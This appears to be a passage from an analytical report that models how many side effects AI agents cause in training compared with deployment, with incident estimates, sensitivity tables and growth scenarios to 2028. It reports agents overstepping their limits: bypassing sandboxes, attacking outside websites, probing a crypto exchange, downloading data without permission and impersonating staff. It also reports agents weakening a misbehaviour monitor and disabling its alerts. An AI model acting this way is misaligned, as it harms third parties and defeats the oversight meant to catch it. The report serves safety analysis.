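The number of incidents is harder to reconcile with other evidence. At the 0.01% bypass rate from Mythos Preview's training, 2 billion runs would include 200,000 bypasses, but California alleges only about 80 losses of control. Even if each of those involved 700 agents, like the July attack, they would account for only 56,000 runs.

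There are several possible reasons for the gap. Most of OpenAI's runs may have involved weaker models or tasks with no tools that could reach a network. OpenAI may not describe a brief bypass with no further consequences as a loss of control. Or its review may have missed many cases. Only missed cases would mean that the true number of side effects is much higher than the recorded number, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gap they explain.

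### How much remains unfound

OpenAI has described the July attack as an outlier, and in severity it may well be one. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that it remains the most severe case OpenAI has identified, even after months of searching. But unauthorised activity in general looks much less unusual. OpenAI said in an earlier update that it had notified dozens of outside organisations. The total has since passed 100, and the company is still searching about 50 petabytes of data.

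Outside researchers have reason to think that more incidents have not been found. The research organisation Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn's article appeared. METR received more than a thousand transcripts for its investigation of the July attack, but it warns that its data was missing some of the relevant activity. The investigation did not cover the earlier training events, so it provides no independent check on them.

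A method used to estimate animal populations could give a rough idea of how many incidents nobody has found. If a company finds A incidents, outsiders independently find B, and M appear on both lists, the total is approximately

A × B ÷ M

Suppose the company finds 80 incidents, outsiders find 10, and five appear on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 10 ÷ 5 = 160. The two lists together contain 85 incidents, so about 75 would remain unfound. The true total could easily be higher, because large and obvious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. The calculation also fails if the company learns about incidents from the outsiders, because the searches are then not independent. This method would require OpenAI to publish its full list with the date it first learned of each incident.

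Delays in detection also make recent months look safer than they were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents listed on OpenAI's disclosure page as of mid-October. Most occurred in May or June, and the latest was on 6 October. In one of the June cases, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The automatic grader that scored its work didn't consistently flag this.

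The security changes after July probably helped, but these dates don't show that they solved most of the problem, because later incidents may not have been discovered yet. OpenAI didn't learn about three of the four June cases in its October update until August or September. If detection still took two to three months, many incidents from October would not be discovered until December or January. Faster monitoring should have shortened the delay, as it did in the September training case, but only for behaviour that the monitors can detect.

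Agents can also interfere with the monitors. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system meant to flag misbehaviour and turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. If agents did this more widely, recorded incidents could fall while side effects rose.

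Outside access may eventually improve the record of incidents. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If it also checked a random sample of rollouts that the monitor hadn't flagged, it could estimate the share of unwanted training actions that OpenAI misses. A comparable estimate for deployment would require a random sample of customers' sessions, with enough information about each customer's instructions to judge which actions were unwanted.

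## Combining the estimates and testing what they depend on

The ratio of side effects in training to side effects in deployment is the product of four ratios: volume, exposure share, unwanted-action rate and uncaught share (1 − c). Suppose training has a tenth as many actions as deployment, and each is a hundredth as likely to be exposed. Suppose also that an exposed action is 100 times as likely to be unwanted in training as in deployment, and that an unwanted one is twice as likely to get past the checks. Training would then cause one fifth as many side effects as deployment (0.1 × 0.01 × 100 × 2 = 0.2).

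If the exposure ratio is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the result is 2, meaning training causes twice as many unwanted exposed actions as deployment. If the exposure ratio stays at 0.01 but exposed actions are equally likely to be unwanted in both settings, the result is 0.002. These results differ by a factor of 1,000, even though both use the same estimates of how many actions agents take.

### The estimate with the earlier ranges

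Because x and q can't vary independently in training, estimating their product, the number of unwanted exposed attempts per million training actions, is safer. The earlier calculation from Mythos Preview's bypass rate gave about 10 per million. The range used here, from 0.3 to 300 per million, is an assumption. At the low end, 0.01% of actions are exposed and 0.3% of those are unwanted, while at the high end the figures are 5% and 0.6%.

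The volume ratio is calculated from the earlier examples of 88 billion training actions and 104 billion deployment actions, and its range runs from a tenth of that value to ten times it. The catch shares are those from before the July 2026 changes. The middle value for deployment's exposure share is 20%, because it is four times the bottom of the range (5%) and a quarter of the top (80%). Using the 40% from earlier examples instead would halve the result.

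With every input at its middle value, the ratio is 0.85 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.001) × 1.7, or about 0.07, so training would cause about 7% as many side effects as deployment. The last two columns show the ratio when one input changes and the others keep their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Ratio at low value | Ratio at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training actions ÷ deployment actions | 0.085 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
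| Unwanted exposed attempts per million training actions | 0.3 | 10 | 300 | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| Exposure share in deployment | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Unwanted-action rate in deployment | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Uncaught share, training ÷ deployment | 0.84 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The rate of unwanted attempts in training has the largest effect on the final ratio, changing it by a factor of 1,000, and is the only input that can push it above 1 by itself. The volume ratio changes the result by a factor of 100. Catch shares change it only about fourfold, though they matter a good deal to anyone trying to reduce side effects.

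### Break-even exposure

Setting the product of the four ratios to 1 and solving for the exposure share in training gives

x₁ = x₂ ÷ [(N₁/N₂) × (q₁/q₂) × ((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₂))]

The table shows the share of training actions that would have to be exposed for training to cause as many side effects as deployment. It assumes that 20% of deployment actions are exposed and that unwanted actions are twice as likely to go uncaught in training as in deployment.

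| Training actions ÷ deployment actions | Unwanted-action rates equal | Rate 5 times as high in training | Rate 100 times as high in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Impossible | Impossible | 10% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

If training and deployment had equal volumes and the rate were five times as high in training, break-even would require 2% of training actions to be exposed, ten times the 0.2% in the earlier middle case. For a developer with ten times as many actions in training as in deployment, break-even would require only 0.2%.

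The last column is easy to misuse. If 0.1% of exposed actions in deployment are unwanted, a rate 100 times as high in training means that 10% of exposed training actions are unwanted. A rate that high is plausible only for a nearly sealed system. The exposure share and the unwanted-action rate should therefore come from the same set of rollouts.

### Carrying the ranges through

Setting all five inputs to their worst values for training gives a ratio of about 1,700, and setting them to their best values gives about 0.000003. Neither is a useful bound, because the inputs are unlikely to all be so extreme at once. If each input independently has a 5% chance of lying beyond its worst value, the chance that all five do is about one in 3 million.

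Multiplying the middle values can underestimate the average. Suppose the rate of unwanted attempts in training is equally likely to be 1 or 100 per million. The middle value on a multiplicative scale is 10 per million, which implies 880,000 attempts in 88 billion actions. But the average of the two rates is 50.5 per million, which implies about 4.4 million attempts.

A simulation avoids both mistakes. It draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies them, repeats this many thousands of times, and records how the results are spread. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a shortcut. Measure how far each range extends from its middle in powers of ten, square these distances, add them, and take the square root:

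√(1² + 1.5² + 0.6² + 1² + 0.3²) ≈ 2.2

If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the ratio therefore extends by a factor of about 150 either side of 0.07, from about 0.0005 to 11. The chance that training causes more side effects than deployment is then about 19%. This figure applies to a developer with many customers, and the ranges behind it are partly guesswork.

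Knowing both action counts exactly would reduce the factor of 150 only to about 84, while knowing the rate of unwanted attempts in training would reduce it to about 37.

The inputs probably aren't independent. A model prone to unwanted actions is likely to take them at a higher rate in both training and deployment. This partly cancels out when the two are compared, so the true range is narrower than independent inputs would imply. But a developer with poor isolation may also have poor monitoring, which widens the range. A simulation can account for these relationships by sampling related inputs jointly.

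### Independent errors and shared failures

Because many training rollouts can share one flaw, their side effects may arrive in clusters that an expected count hides. Suppose two developers each expect 1,000 side effects a year. The first has 1,000 unconnected errors, while at the second, about once a year, a shared flaw leads to 1,000 unauthorised actions. If failures are independent of one another and each causes m side effects, the standard deviation of the annual total is

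√(H × m)

The standard deviation of the yearly number of side effects is about 32 for the first developer and 1,000 for the second. The first would have between about 940 and 1,060 side effects in 95% of years. The second would have none in 37% of years, 1,000 in another 37%, and at least 2,000 in the remaining 26%.

A year without a shared failure is therefore weak evidence that training is safe. If such failures happen once a decade on average, there is a 61% chance of going five years without one. The expected ratio can also be a poor guide to a typical year. Suppose deployment causes 5,000 independent side effects a year, and training has a one-in-ten chance each year of a failure that causes 100,000. Training would cause twice as many side effects as deployment on average, but none in nine years out of ten.

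The size of a failure depends on both how many agents have access to an opening and how many use it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a security evaluation with internet access in which the company's engineers invented a name for the target that happened to match a real domain. In the vast majority of runs the models attacked only the simulated target, but in a handful they also tried to get into the real one. Communication between agents can also make a failure much larger, as it did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

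Deployment has shared failures too, since a faulty update can reach millions of customers on the same day, but their agents would mostly repeat the same mistake on separate computers. Agents that share a training network can combine their efforts against one target, and by sending 1,000 requests to one company's servers, they may find a way in that no single request would have revealed. However, closing one opening can end a shared failure, whereas unconnected errors have to be repaired one by one.

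### Severity and consent

The ratio of total harm in training to total harm in deployment equals the ratio of side effects multiplied by the ratio of their average severity. If the ratio of side effects is 0.07, the average side effect in training would have to be about 14 times as harmful as one in deployment for the two totals to be equal. This doesn't seem impossible if most side effects in deployment are unrequested edits that users can undo.

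It also matters who bears the harm. Customers chose to use an agent, benefit from its work and can limit what it does, whereas people whose website an agent attacks during training did not choose to be involved. But a customer who asks an agent to tidy a folder hasn't agreed to lose the only copy of a file. Deployed agents also affect outsiders, for example when they email the wrong people.

Nobody has published the share of side effects that harm third parties in either training or deployment, but suppose it is 90% in training and 5% in deployment. The ratio of training to deployment for third-party side effects is then 0.07 × 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or about 1.3, so training harms third parties slightly more often even though it causes far fewer side effects overall. If half of training's side effects affect the developer's own servers instead, the ratio drops to 0.7.

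Unwanted actions can create work and expense even when they fail. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) finding that its agents' attempts against real people and organisations in July were unsuccessful and, as far as it knew, caused no real-world harm. UK AISI still had to notify GitHub and the users its agents had contacted, and help remove what the agents had left behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, without accessing private data. METR (2026) estimates that its investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. These incidents all arose from evaluation, but a similar failure in training would probably require similar work.

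### The case that training rivals deployment

Large developers may run billions of rollouts a year. Thousands of agents can use the same opening for weeks, and reinforcement learning can reward them for using it.

At the middle values of the other inputs, training would match deployment if agents made about 140 unwanted exposed attempts per million actions, or 12 million in a year. In the earlier example, 32,000 agents shared an opening for 40 days and took 3.1 billion actions. If 2% of those actions went outside and 5% of those were unauthorised, the agents would make 3.1 million unwanted attempts. Four such openings in a year would be enough for training to match deployment.

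However, known incidents don't come close to this number, and many of the most serious ones happened in evaluation. The number of rollouts may also be lower than R&D spending suggests. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. These points make parity less likely for a large developer but don't rule it out, because developers are still finding old incidents.

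### The case that it does not

Deployed agents take so many actions on real files and accounts that even a low rate of mistakes produces a large total. At the middle values (104 billion actions, 20% of them exposed, and 0.1% of those unwanted), deployment produces about 21 million attempts a year, compared with 880,000 in training. The deployment figure covers only one product's interactive sessions.

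This argument depends heavily on the unwanted-action rate in deployment. The two settings would be equal if that rate were about 0.007% instead of 0.1%. That is just below the assumed range, but a less extreme rate would also make them equal if deployment's exposure share were somewhat lower.

A count that includes every unrequested edit is also a poor measure of serious harm. UK AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and the models it tested were not commercially available in those configurations. Suppose one in 1,000 side effects is serious in deployment, compared with one in 20 in training. The ratio of serious side effects in training to those in deployment is then 0.07 × 50 = 3.5. The case that deployment is the larger source is therefore fairly strong for all side effects counted together, but much weaker for intrusions into outside systems.

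### Three scenarios to 2028

The forecasts allow for much more activity in both settings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Using Anthropic as a test case, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Chip supply may be a tighter limit, since Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) expected in May that chips would be in short supply for the next 12 to 18 months.

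The scenarios below start from the middle values for 2026 and assume that the cost of an action stays the same. They are illustrations for one large developer, so they are mainly useful for showing how different growth rates change the result.

**Rollout growth outpaces agent use.** This scenario extends a recent trend at Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's compute spending on training, research and internal use grew from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. Its compute spending on paying and free users grew from at most $1.14 billion to at most $3.02 billion. If both trends continue for two years, R&D spending grows about 24-fold and spending on users sevenfold. The scenario also assumes that the share of R&D compute spent on agent rollouts doubles, so training actions grow 49-fold.

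This may overstate the shift towards training, because the R&D figure includes internal use, which is growing fast. Spending may also understate the growth in work done by customers' agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high. Part of that difference could come from doing more work per dollar spent, although prices and profit margins also affect it.

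**Agent use outpaces rollouts.** The research firm IDC expects 79.4 million active agents worldwide in 2026 and 2.216 billion in 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：智能体重塑算力基础设施*. At that growth rate, there would be about 420 million in 2028, 5.3 times as many as in 2026. Gartner (2026) expects the computing cost of each agentic workflow to increase more than fivefold through 2028. If each workflow contains five times as many actions and each agent completes as many workflows as before, deployment actions grow about 26-fold. Training actions grow ninefold, in line with OpenAI's compute spending.

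Gartner forecasts a cost, and some of the increase could come from longer histories or more reasoning rather than more actions. IDC's token forecast doesn't help check this, because it has token use growing by 4,822.6% a year, or nearly six million times in four years. Goldman Sachs forecast a 24-fold increase by 2030.

The developer's compute budget would have room for this growth. In the earlier worked example, customers' agents used 20% of all compute. If their use grew 26-fold while the budget grew ninefold, their share would rise to about 59%, leaving at most 41% for R&D and all other uses. A shift towards inference is plausible. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) forecasts that inference's share of combined spending on training and inference platforms will rise from 58.6% in 2025 to 71.7% in 2030.

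**Isolation improves tenfold.** Training and deployment actions both grow ninefold, but agents make one unwanted exposed attempt per million training actions instead of ten. Reducing outside access tenfold might not achieve this, because the reduction could remove only legitimate connections and leave the number of unwanted attempts unchanged.

Developers have reasons to improve isolation even when it slows them down. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

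The next table combines the scenarios with the earlier estimates. The probabilities in the last column are calculated as if the 2028 estimates were only as uncertain as the current ones, although a forecast should have a wider range.

| Scenario | Training actions a year | Deployment actions a year | Unwanted attempts in training | Unwanted attempts in deployment | Ratio of side effects | Chance that training causes more |
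|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 starting point | 88 billion | 104 billion | 0.88 million | 21 million | 0.07 | 19% |
| Rollout growth outpaces agent use | 4.3 trillion | 0.73 trillion | 43 million | 146 million | 0.5 | about 40% |
| Agent use outpaces rollouts | 0.79 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 7.9 million | 550 million | 0.025 | about 10% |
| Isolation improves tenfold | 0.79 trillion | 0.94 trillion | 0.79 million | 187 million | 0.007 | about 5% |

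The totals may be physically possible. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models at once. If each agent took an action every 80 seconds, the rate given earlier for Anthropic's internal agents, they would take 13 trillion to 67 trillion actions a year. In the first scenario, a single developer would need between 7% and 39% of that capacity. The 39% share, which follows from the lower capacity estimate, is hard to believe unless much of the training uses smaller models.

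IDC (2025) is a rare source that forecasts actions themselves. It expects more than a billion agents to take 217 billion actions a day in 2029, or at most 217 each. At that rate, 420 million agents would take about 33 trillion actions in 2028, and the second scenario's developer would account for about 8% of them. But IDC also expects only 3.7 trillion tokens a day, or 17 per action, which is far too few for a typical agent, so its action count is only a rough indication of scale.

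Better hardware may affect the total numbers of actions more than the ratio between training and deployment. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Developers can use the extra capacity for training rollouts as well as for serving customers.

Better checks on customers' agents would raise the ratio by reducing side effects in deployment. IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026) reports an IDC prediction that 70% of the world's 2,000 largest companies will be able to verify their agents' decisions continuously by 2028, compared with 14% today. If continuous verification stops 80% of unwanted actions before they take effect, companies without it stop 10%, and every company's agents make the same number of attempts, the uncaught share would fall from 80% to 41%. In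 the third scenario, this would roughly double the ratio to 0.014, even though training had become no more dangerous.

The ratio can also fall despite little progress in training. In the third scenario, tenfold better isolation lowers unwanted attempts only from 880,000 to 790,000, because agents take nine times as many actions. Reducing attempts tenfold by 2028 would require isolation to improve about 90-fold.
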